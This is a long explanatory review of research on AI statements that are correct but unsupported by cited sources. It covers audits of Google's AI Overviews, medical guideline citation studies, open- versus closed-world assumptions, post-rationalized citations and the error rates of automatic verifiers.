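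The experts considered more than 85% of the sentences correct in many fields. About 35% of the medical sentences and 31% of the legal ones lacked complete support. If medicine was one of the fields above 85%, at least 20% of the medical sentences were considered correct but lacked complete support.

The experts were often unsure, calling only a little over half of all sentences definitely correct. "Correct" here also includes "probably correct". Most sentences were rated by just one expert. The systems are also three years old, and some cited sources badly even for their time. When GPT-4 had to supply web addresses from memory, it named plausible sites such as nih.gov for medical claims, but more than 60% of the time the page was about something else. The 20% figure is therefore better treated as a sign that the pattern predates current models than as an estimate of how often it occurs in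 them.

### A million articles checked against Wikipedia

The encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini wrote for Saeed and Razniewski contain far more claims, but each claim has only one label. Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% of claims that Wikipedia supported with the model's score of about 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Nearly all of the remaining claims (30.5% of the total) were neither supported nor contradicted by Wikipedia, so the lower figure could reflect gaps in Wikipedia as much as gaps in the model's knowledge.

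If Wikipedia and the verdicts are right, between 68.4% and 98.9% of the claims are correct. The claims Wikipedia doesn't settle are probably less accurate than the ones it does, because Wikipedia is more likely to leave out obscure details, which models tend to know less well. Wikipedia supported 98% of the claims it settled, so if the rest were equally accurate, about 30% of all claims would be correct but unsupported. When Min and colleagues looked up 30 unsupported facts elsewhere, only 3 had any backing, but older models had written those. The share of GPT-5-mini's unsettled claims that are correct is therefore probably between 10% and 98%.

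The low rate of contradiction (1.2%) is more informative, because it means a reader who compared these articles with Wikipedia would rarely find a direct conflict. A human annotator rechecked 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, and found only 24 contradictions, so some of the reported conflicts were probably not real.

The share of claims that a reference can't verify depends heavily on the subjects. In a trial run of 500 articles with the same settings, only 6.0% of claims were unverifiable, perhaps because the run stayed closer to well-known subjects. The full run covered much less familiar subjects, and Wikipedia had no page for 43% of them. For those, Saeed and Razniewski used a list of 133 vetted websites. Where they found usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims.

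### Google's AI Overviews

Compared with encyclopedia articles written by research models, Google's AI Overviews are much closer to what most people read. They are summaries, written by a version of Google's Gemini model, that appear above the ordinary search results with links to web pages.

At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested whether Google's AI overviews were correct and whether the pages they linked to supported them. It ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 using SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions with known answers. It repeated them in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The newspaper's article, also published as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the share of overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. Among correct overviews, the share containing something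 that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures shows that overviews that were correct but not fully supported rose from about 31% of the total to about 51%.

An overview could count toward the 51% even if its sources supported the answer, because Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on everything in the overview. For example, an overview could give the right year for a museum's opening, link to a page that confirms it, and fail because of an unsupported remark about the building. The cited sources supported 67% of individual claims. Oumi also compared each overview only with the fragments of text that Google's links pointed to, so the rest of the page may have contained the missing support.

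Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three points. This addresses the errors but not the difference from real searches. Oumi also has an interest in the result, because it sells tools for building models like the one that produced its support verdicts.

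### Why two audits disagree: 89% and 47%

Two academic audits of AI Overviews appeared in October 2026, with very different results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the cited pages backed 89.0% of claims. No cited page mentioned 6.98% of claims, a cited page contradicted 2.66%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.39%. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found support for 47.1% of the cited health statements they could check.

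| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches, March–April 2026 | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 |
| Unit | Claims with a single fact | Paragraphs and bullet points |
| Pages that could provide support | Any page cited in the overview | Only pages cited for that statement |
| Verifier | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a general language model | HallOumi, a smaller model trained to check claims |
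| Number checked | 98,020 claims | 12,175 statements |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1% |

Differences in the questions' subject matter, length and clinical difficulty don't come close to explaining the 42-point gap. Half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, but health was their best category, with 94.8% of claims supported. That category included only 74 overviews, however. Agnoli and colleagues took their health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. These questions averaged 44 words, much longer than a normal search, but support was still only 49.9% on the shorter ones. Support was only about six points lower for questions that called for more clinical knowledge than for simple ones.

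The verifier explains part of it. Two people checked 100 of the health statements and considered 67 supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67, a *sensitivity* of 76.1%. Of the 33 that the coders rejected, it rejected 30, a *specificity* of 90.9%. Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to estimate what the coders would have found in the full set:

corrected support = (observed support + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

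With the observed 47.1%, the corrected rate is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 56.7%. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. Grok's few known mistakes went the other way. Human annotators disagreed with two verdicts in a sample of 100, and both were too lenient.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from which pages each audit accepted as support. Xu and colleagues' verifier checked each claim against every readable page the overview cited, typically about eight, and passed it if any of them supported it. Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages attached to the statement in question. Suppose an overview on head injuries puts a correct warning about vomiting next to a link that doesn't mention it, but a page linked two lines further down does. The warning would pass Xu and colleagues' audit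 and fail Agnoli and colleagues'. The first rule is better for finding out whether the model made something up, and the second for finding out whether readers who click the link will find support for the statement.

The unit of checking has a less predictable effect. A paragraph passed if at least half of its factual sentences were supported, which is lenient. But a sentence with three facts needed a single passage on one page to support all three, while Xu and colleagues would have checked each fact separately and across all pages. They also accepted the 4.4% of claims that the pages supported only in broader or vaguer terms.

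The denominators differ too. Agnoli and colleagues scored only about half of the 24,060 statements in the health overviews. They left out headings, conversational remarks, and 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting those 4,996 as unsupported would lower the share with support from 47.1% to 33.4%. They also left out statements whose support might have been on a page they couldn't open. Xu and colleagues, who didn't collect pages from social media or video sites, instead counted a claim against the overview if only such a page supported it. If every claim that might have had this kind of support did have it, their rate of inconsistent claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

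Neither of these support rates measures truth, and some of the unsupported claims in the larger audit were very likely true. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims were consistent with their sources. Most of those searches were for weather forecasts, and the overviews took current temperatures and chances of rain from Google's live data. The numbers had changed by the time Xu and colleagues' program collected the cited weather pages, so a temperature that was correct when the overview gave it could be counted as unsupported.

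### Did better-supported health answers score higher?

Agnoli and colleagues also measured the overviews' medical quality. Physicians wrote criteria for each HealthBench question, which award points for things a good answer should include and deduct them for errors. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

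Support was a poor guide to whether an overview was correct. The correlation between an overview's support rate and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with accuracy alone was also 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on the combined measure, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. Among the shorter questions the correlation was 0.06, too small to be of use to a reader.

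About 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for leaving something out and 11% were for stating something wrong, so the accuracy score is not the percentage of statements that are true. Of the 861 overviews given a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. Because so few failed and so little was supported, many of the unsupported statements were presumably correct. But the general check was lenient, and 28% of the overviews that passed it contained a specific mistake that physicians had warned against. Where physicians had named such a mistake, 22.2% of overviews made it.

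The result also applies to whole overviews rather than individual statements. An overview with poor support could earn a high score because its few well-supported statements were the ones the physicians wanted. Scoring each statement for both truth and support would show whether this happened, but the physicians' criteria describe what a whole answer should contain.

### Medical citations and research reports

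The health audit was preceded by SourceCheckup, an automated system for checking whether chatbots' medical citations support what they write. The final paper, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports that doctors' independent assessments backed up the automated results. Its preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes tests of five leading models on 1,200 medical questions, with more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between about 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported. When GPT-4 could search for sources before answering, about 30% of its statements still lacked support, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

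Figures for whole responses usually look worse than figures for single statements, because one unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail. In Xu and colleagues' audit, for instance, 89.0% of claims were supported, but only 41.9% of overviews were supported throughout. The range of 50% to 90% is for whole responses, so it isn't comparable with the audit's 11%, which is for single claims. The closest match to that 11% is GPT-4's 30%. It too is only an upper limit on the share of statements that are correct but unsupported, because SourceCheckup doesn't test whether a statement is true.

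The same limit applies to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study with a more confusing label. It tested 14 models as deep research agents, which are systems in which a language model runs many web searches and then writes a long report with citations. The questions came from two research benchmarks. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. On the third test, called Fact Check, scores ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

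The Fact Check score measures whether the cited page supports a sentence, although Onweller and colleagues describe it as "factual accuracy". A sentence scores 1 if the page supports it, and 0 if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. A true sentence with the wrong link therefore scores the same as an invented one. The program that matched sentences to links may have added to the failures, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't meant to support.

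Onweller and colleagues varied the number of times two models could use their search tools, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes the models less accurate. That may be right, but the scores would also fall if a model with a hundred open pages wrote true sentences and cited the wrong pages for them.

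## Why do some correct statements have no supporting source?

No reference contains every true statement, so evaluators have to decide what to conclude when a reference doesn't include a claim. Database researchers call the two simplest answers the *closed-world assumption*, that anything missing from the database is false, and the *open-world assumption*, that it may be true or false.

### Open and closed worlds

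*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with a small entry on the physicist Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship but leaves out her Russian and French citizenships.

| Question | In the entry? | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she a Polish citizen? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
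| Was she a French citizen? | No | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Was she an Australian citizen? | No | No | Unknown | No |

The closed-world assumption gives the wrong answer about France. The open-world assumption avoids that mistake, but it never allows the answer "no", even about Australia. Razniewski and colleagues consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for a company's list of its own employees or the membership of a major sports league, because somebody keeps those lists complete. Most large knowledge bases built from the web use the open-world assumption.

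An evaluator who treats every unsupported claim as false is making the closed-world assumption, perhaps without noticing. FActScore's use of only two labels encourages this. A separate label for claims the source doesn't address fits the open-world assumption, under which an unsupported claim may still be true.

The choice doesn't have to be the same for the whole reference. For each kind of fact, Razniewski and colleagues define a database's recall as

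recall = true facts of that kind in the database / all true facts of that kind.

A database's recall is the share of true facts it contains, whereas a verifier's recall is the share of unsupported claims it catches. Curie's entry has a recall of 1/3 for citizenships and 1 for birthplaces, since it lists her only birthplace. If an editor marks the birthplaces as complete, a program can safely conclude that she wasn't born in Paris. Similar reasoning could work for a guideline. Its list of recommended first treatments may well be complete, so a drug's absence from the list is evidence against a claim that the guideline recommends it as a first treatment. Its remarks about side effects are probably incomplete, so the absence of a side effect is only weak evidence that the drug doesn't cause it.

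Some gaps arise because the people or programs that built the database missed facts in their sources. Razniewski and colleagues report that the best programs for extracting facts from text found only 75% of them on a popular test. Clinical guidelines often put doses and thresholds in tables and flowcharts. A program that extracts only the prose will miss them, so a correct claim about a dose will look unsupported.

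### Restoring deleted facts

In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) measured how often correct facts lack support in text. They used a knowledge graph, in which each fact links two things by a relation. For example, "form of government" links Australia to constitutional monarchy. Answering their test questions often means following several links. A program randomly deleted links that the questions depended on, with a probability of 20% or 40%, and the systems under test had to fill the gaps. Because Kang and colleagues knew which facts the program had deleted, they could judge whether a restored fact was correct without looking for supporting text.

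They compared Generate-on-Graph (GoG) with their own system, TGComplete. GoG has a language model supply each missing fact from memory. TGComplete looks for the fact in Wikipedia articles and leaves the gap if it can't find enough support. A restored fact counted as correct if it matched a deleted fact or one still in the graph.

For every correct fact, Kang and colleagues then searched the full text of 6,040 Wikipedia articles for any that named both things the fact connects. A separate language model read the matches and judged whether they stated the fact. For 76–96% of the correct facts, depending on the system and the set of questions, no article did. An ordinary search had found no support for 86–96%, so the exhaustive search added little. Most of the extra matches were coincidences. For example, the only article that mentioned both English and Cyprus, when checking the fact that people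 speak English in Cyprus, did so because of a king, James II of Cyprus.

Kang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between databases and prose. Few people write sentences about identification numbers, or about the intermediate entries that databases use to link several facts. Other facts concern obscure people and places, or are spread over several sentences or documents. But even among correct commonsense facts, 88–92% had no supporting passage.

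The range of 76–96% still overstates how many of the facts have no support anywhere. A fact counted as supported only if a single article named both things and stated the link between them, so a fact that two articles established together didn't count. Kang and colleagues also left out tables, Wikipedia's summary boxes and the rest of the web. The unsupported share is probably much lower for medical claims checked against guidelines, because guidelines consist largely of sentences written for doctors.

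In one set of GoG's facts, about 96% of the correct facts and about 96% of the incorrect ones had no supporting passage within a 50-word window. Lack of support therefore gave an evaluator almost no information about whether a fact in that set was wrong.

### Accepting only supported facts

A system could respond to this uncertainty by using only the facts it can trace to a text. TGComplete does so with a score:

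score = 0.35 × agreement + 0.65 × entailment.

Agreement rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles in which the two things appear together. Entailment is 1 if a language model judges that the passages state the fact, 0.6 if it is uncertain, and 0 if it judges that they don't. TGComplete weights agreement by 0.35 and entailment by 0.65, adds them, and accepts a fact that scores at least 0.5. A fact judged to be entailed therefore always meets the threshold, and one judged not to be entailed never does. An uncertain one gets 0.39 from entailment and needs some agreement to pass. TGComplete also rejects facts that conflict with the graph, such as a second birthplace for the same person. After a rejection it searches again, up to twice, with the same threshold.

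In the tests with 40% deletion, between 24% and 50% of the facts that TGComplete rejected were correct, but it answered about as many questions correctly as GoG, which accepts everything. Across four sets of 300 questions, its accuracy ranged from 1.0 point below GoG's to 4.3 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With sets this small, the tests could have missed a real loss of about five points on the harder questions.

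Rejecting so many correct facts did little harm because the systems' answers rarely depended on them. Kang and colleagues traced GoG's correct answers in the same tests and found that 95–97% didn't depend on any unsupported restored fact. Either the graph contained another route to the answer or the language model could produce the answer without the graph. But if a system deletes a correct sentence about a side effect from a written answer to a patient because it can't find a source, the patient doesn't get that information. The result therefore supports strict checks on a system's intermediate steps more than strict checks on what it finally tells people.

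TGComplete was also less strict than its design suggests. A different language model reviewed the facts TGComplete had accepted and judged that the passages stated only 12–17% of them, compared with 2–3% for GoG. So the experiment doesn't show how a system would perform using only well-supported facts. Kang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they applied TGComplete's filter to GoG's facts. The filter rejected 77–89% of them, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points on one set of questions and 2.0 on the other.

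### Quotations that are too narrow

Sometimes the reference does support a claim, but the model quotes too little of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verifiable by Construction*, using four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model wrote 222 questions from sections of these guidelines. For each question, fourteen models received the same retrieved sections and had to answer in two or three short sentences, with a word-for-word quotation after each claim.

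A program checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model then judged whether the quotations attached to a claim supported every part of it. The model's input was only the question, the claim and the quotations, which is about what a busy clinician would see without opening the guideline.

Claude Opus 5, for instance, recommended that a pregnant patient take low-dose aspirin (81 mg a day) from 12 weeks' gestation to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation it gave confirmed the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting time, so the claim counted as only partly supported.

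Zhang and colleagues next had a language model look for the missing evidence in the sections each model had read. The table shows the results for seven of the 14 models, as percentages of all claims each model made.

| Model | Had a genuine quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
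| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

For Claude Opus 5, almost half of all claims had full support in the sections but not in the quotations. The judge found no quotation from Claude Opus 5 that contradicted its claim, and only two claims whose quotations gave no support at all. A reader who saw only the 37.1% might wrongly conclude that the model had made up most of its advice.

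The remaining 14.9% comes to 98 of the model's 658 claims. Thirteen had no valid quotation, and the search failed to find the missing evidence for another 29. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the search on the other 56. Most of those 56 claims stated a recommendation more strongly than the quotation did, applied it to more patients, or turned an association into a cause. A longer quotation wouldn't necessarily fix those problems.

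The figures after the search may be somewhat too high. The program confirmed that the newly found words were in the guideline, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a second judgment on whether those words filled the gap. They also didn't test whether the claims were clinically correct.

Part of the gap between models comes from the length of their claims, since longer claims contain more details that need support. Just over half of the claims that Claude Opus 5 backed with a genuine quotation were at least 35 words long. Of these, 28.1% had full support, compared with 59.3% of those under 25 words. Length doesn't explain the whole gap, because 72.1% of GPT-5.4's long claims had full support.

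The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supported every point in the claim, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Quotations became about 27% longer on average. A low score on this kind of test can therefore be partly due to the model following its instructions.

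### What the doctors knew

People also write correct statements that their sources don't support, often because they know more than the source contains. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues examined 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home. Two senior medical students compared each summary with one section of the patient's record, a short account of the hospital stay. They accepted general medical advice without a source but marked any detail about the patient that the section didn't support.

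They marked 286 spans of text, nearly three per summary. The section contradicted 15 of them and did not mention or only partly covered the other 271, which included 52 medical conditions and 35 details about time. Hegselmann and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, but say they usually shouldn't count as errors. A doctor may have learned something at the bedside and never written it down, or recorded it in another part of the file. A treatment plan may also have changed just before the patient left.

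Nobody checked the 286 spans against the full record, so we don't know how many were true. The labels are also uncertain, since the two students independently agreed on only a little over half of them and settled the rest by discussion. Still, a doctor who treated the patient had good reasons for most of these details, and an evaluator with only one section of the record couldn't have known them.

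The same kind of detail is much less trustworthy when it comes from a model that has seen only that section. Hegselmann and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the 100 summaries written by doctors, and another on versions with the unsupported details removed or replaced. On 20 new patients, the first copy produced an average of 2.60 unsupported or contradicted details per summary and the second 1.55. One of the first copy's summaries included an instruction to increase the diabetes drug metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that wasn't in its source. The model had apparently learned to imitate the writing of someone who knew the patient. A support check would mark both this imitation and a doctor's undocumented knowledge as unsupported.

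### Models that answer from memory

Models have learned many facts that aren't in the passages they receive. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated questions by whether the accompanying passages contained enough information to answer them. Passages counted as sufficient if they allowed a definite and plausible answer, even a wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted the questions, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

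When the passages they were given didn't contain enough information to answer, the leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. But with these passages, models also correctly answered some questions that they couldn't answer without them.

One question, for example, was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the passages, this was a video game, and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons. They didn't include the fact that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series, but a model could easily guess it. Other questions needed an outside fact, such as which role an actress had played in a sitcom. In these cases, the answer drew on both the source and the model's memory, so it would fail a strict check against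 the source.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time, and one choosing between two bands also has a good chance. Joren and colleagues list mistakes by the sorting and grading models as another explanation. A correct but unsupported answer is therefore not always evidence that the model knew something.

Passages that don't contain the answer can also make a model more willing to guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions when it had no passages and 52% when it had some. If a guess is right, an evaluator will find a correct claim that the passages don't support.

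### Citations added afterwards

A model that answers from memory may still cite a source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it is given one document that states this fact and another about Berlin's nightlife. If it cites the first, the citation supports the claim, even though the model could have answered without the document. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the claim is true but the cited source doesn't support it.

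To test for this, Wallat and colleagues took an answer from Command R+, a model designed to cite documents, and copied a few words of it into a document the model hadn't cited for those words. They then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

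Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison in which they planted nothing. The comparison matters most for documents the model had already cited, because it cited all of them somewhere in its answer even without the planted words. A high citation rate for these documents can therefore be meaningless unless the evaluator checks which sentence each citation belongs to. For relevant but uncited documents, the planted words led the model to cite them for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on one based on web pages.

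In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. This shows that matching words can influence which passage the model cites, but not that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the article and then cited the wrong passage.

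Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for reliance on memory more directly by replacing a date or other value throughout the passages with a false one and repeating the question. A model that reported the false value had used the passages, and one that kept its original answer had relied on memory. Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from memory. Among the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, roughly the same rate as for claims taken from the passages.

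Abbas and colleagues' method deliberately produces claims that are usually correct but that the passages contradict. How often models make such claims depends partly on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-14B kept its own answer 8.5% of the time when a date was moved by two to five years, and 17.6% of the time when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its answers at the default setting, the same model reported the false value but objected that the source seemed wrong. A reader would probably find that more useful than either answer alone.

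Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a source supports a claim can't reveal whether the claim came from memory, because a model will choose a citation that agrees with what it has written. Their argument is convincing for ordinary passages, which often contain the true answer. It fits their own experiment less well, because the altered passages no longer contained the value the model remembered. The entailment models they used should have detected the mismatch, but did no better than chance.

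### Claims that need several passages

Some claims follow from a source even though no single passage states them. In an example from Joren and colleagues, one passage of a text names Alice as Bob's mother, and another says that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Together, they imply that Bob was born in New York. A verifier can find support for this claim if it reads both passages together, but not if it checks them one at a time.

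Medical advice often combines statements from different passages. Suppose one chapter of a guideline says that the kidneys remove a certain drug from the body, and another says to reduce the dose of any such drug in patients with advanced kidney disease. A chatbot that recommends a lower dose for a patient with advanced kidney disease who takes this drug has combined the two correctly. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by letting a model attach several quotations to a claim and judging them together. Kang and colleagues don't allow for this, which is one reason their figures are so high.

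Supporting a statement can take an impractical number of passages. Another question from Joren and colleagues is how many cyclists have won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. To verify an answer, someone has to compare lists of winners across races and years, so the best citation would include both the lists and the calculation.

Combining passages also makes it easier to accept unsupported claims. Kang and colleagues warn that language models tend to find support in incomplete evidence, and a model with many passages has more opportunities to connect ones that don't belong together. In the kidney example, the second chapter might apply only to patients who aren't on dialysis. A verifier that overlooks this condition would approve the wrong dose for a patient on dialysis.

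Sometimes a correct statement depends on ordinary knowledge that the source leaves out. If a text says that Ali lives in Paris and took a train from there to Marseille, Joren and colleagues consider the text sufficient to conclude that Ali lives in France, because no train runs from Paris, Texas, to Marseille. As with the summary about the Masters Tournament, a strict verifier would reject the conclusion. A verifier that allows outside knowledge needs a rule for how much medical knowledge counts as ordinary.

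### Claims that something is absent

A claim that something didn't happen or doesn't exist is harder to support with a quotation. Razniewski and colleagues point out that the number of true negative statements is practically infinite. For example, Marie Curie didn't discover uranium, but no biography could list everything she didn't discover. A knowledge base can record only the most interesting negative statements, such as the fact that Stephen Hawking never won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

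A source can support a negative claim in three ways. It may state the claim outright. It may give a fact that implies the claim, such as a birthplace in Warsaw when the claim is that someone wasn't born in Paris. Or it may contain a list that the evaluator knows to be complete. If a knowledge base lists every winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics and Hawking isn't among them, the whole list supports the claim that he didn't win, although no single entry does.

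Under the closed-world assumption, a source's silence counts as evidence against an ordinary claim but as support for a claim of absence. If a drug guideline doesn't mention an interaction between two drugs, a closed-world verifier would accept the claim that they don't interact. That could be dangerous if nobody considered the combination when writing the guideline. An open-world verifier would return "silent", which is safer but leaves many correct claims of absence unsupported.

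The statement "the guideline doesn't mention an interaction between these two drugs" describes what a document contains, not whether the drugs interact, so someone can check it by reading the whole guideline. A verifier given only five retrieved passages can't check it, however relevant they are, because the search could have missed a chapter that mentions an interaction. Good evidence for this kind of claim would be a record of what the program searched and which terms it used, but few citation-checking systems have a place for such a record.

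Zhang and colleagues' filter removes statements such as "no relevant information was found" before they reach the judge. This keeps a model from losing points when its answer states that the guidelines don't cover something. But the scores then don't measure whether such statements are true, and a model's support score won't drop if its answer reports finding no guidance when the model had been given it.

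### Different guidelines and editions

A correct claim can have good support in a guideline the evaluator didn't choose. The 2025 American Heart Association guideline in Zhang and colleagues' collection sets a general blood pressure goal of below 130/80 for adults. Another medical society might set a higher goal for people over 80 because it gives more weight to the risk of falls. A chatbot that recommended the higher goal to an 85-year-old would then agree with one guideline and contradict the other. The two societies may agree about all the evidence and differ only on how to balance benefit and harm, so more research wouldn't necessarily show which goal is right.

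A claim that names its source mostly avoids this problem. "The 2025 American Heart Association guideline sets a goal of below 130/80" is true or false regardless of what other societies recommend. But it is less useful to a patient, who wants to know what blood pressure to aim for.

New editions cause similar mismatches. Zhang and colleagues gave their question-writing model an example about the "current 2018 guidelines" on cholesterol, although their collection contains the 2026 guideline. The collection might not support an accurate answer based on the 2018 text, and might even contradict it. Models are likely to produce such mismatches even when the question doesn't mention an old edition, because their training data may contain years of discussion of that edition and little about its replacement. A claim can match one version of a guideline and fail against another, as it can with the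 live weather data behind some of Google's AI Overviews, though guidelines change far more slowly.

An old edition can also support a claim that is no longer correct, as the 2000 guideline on peanuts did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their collection includes a guideline from 2019 alongside two from 2026.

Finally, the guideline may not cover the question. Zhang and colleagues wrote all 222 questions from sections of their guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers, and they describe this as close to the best case for the models. Real patients also ask whether they can crush a tablet, or what to do if they miss a dose while traveling across time zones. A pharmacist may know the answer, but there is little reason to include it in a guideline on blood pressure.

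In their prompt, Zhang and colleagues instruct models to say they couldn't find guidance in such cases instead of answering from general knowledge. Like TGComplete's rule, this avoids unsupported claims but also leaves out some correct ones. If the drug's official label were added to the reference, the model could cite it to answer the question about crushing tablets.

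## How reliable are automatic verdicts on support?

A verifier can raise a *false alarm*, calling a claim unsupported when the reference supports it, or *miss* an unsupported claim by passing it as supported. A single accuracy figure combines the two mistakes, but they have different effects. False alarms make a model look less faithful to its sources than it is and inflate the count of correct but unsupported claims. Misses lead readers to think that unsupported claims have a source.

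False alarms distort a reported rate most when the reference supports most claims, because the verifier then has so many chances to raise one. Suppose a guideline supports 950 of 1,000 claims. A verifier wrongly flags 10% of those and correctly flags 90% of the other 50. It raises 95 false alarms and catches 45 unsupported claims, which makes 140 flags. The evaluator reports that 14% of claims are unsupported, almost three times the real figure of 5%, and about two-thirds of the flags are wrong. The same verifier would give these results on other sets of claims:

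| Really unsupported | Flagged as unsupported | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.6% | 16% |
| 5% | 14.0% | 32% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 69% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 90% |

In the last row, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. An evaluator who tests the verifier on a set where half the claims are unsupported will therefore get the right rate of unsupported claims, and may then trust the verifier on answers where most of its flags are wrong.

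A false-alarm rate of 10% is also optimistic. HallOumi, the verifier in Agnoli and colleagues' audit of health overviews, rejected 23.9% of the statements human coders considered supported. A cardiology audit, covered in the next section, found a precision of only 44.7–50.6%.

### Two verifiers and 2,000 claims from Reddit

Evaluators rarely know the real rate, and a second verifier can give a very different estimate of it. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit users' posts and comments. They gave 2,000 claims from its answers to two verifiers: MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against text, and GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI. The verifiers checked each claim against the comments that the answer quoted, then those it listed but didn't quote, and finally eight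 similar comments that Reddit Answers had retrieved but not shown.

MiniCheck found no support anywhere for 28.8% of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Agreement between the two models' verdicts (kappa) was 0.42 for the quoted comments and 0.09, barely better than chance, for the retrieved comments that users never saw. The number of claims both models flagged can be calculated from the published totals.

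| | GPT-4o-mini flagged | GPT-4o-mini passed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck flagged | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| MiniCheck passed | 2.3% | 68.9% |

If the two sets of flags were unrelated, they would overlap on about 3.2% of claims (28.8% × 11.0%). The actual overlap is 8.7%, most likely because many of the claims flagged by both verifiers really do lack support. But both verifiers may also wrongly flag claims that paraphrase heavily or combine several comments, and Goyal and colleagues report that Reddit Answers often does both.

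So the true share of unsupported claims could be below 8.7%. It could also be above 31.1%, the share that at least one verifier flagged, because both verifiers could have passed the same unsupported claim. Goyal and colleagues call the overlap between the verifiers' flags a conservative signal that some claims lack support, and say that they can't identify the true rate from their measurements.

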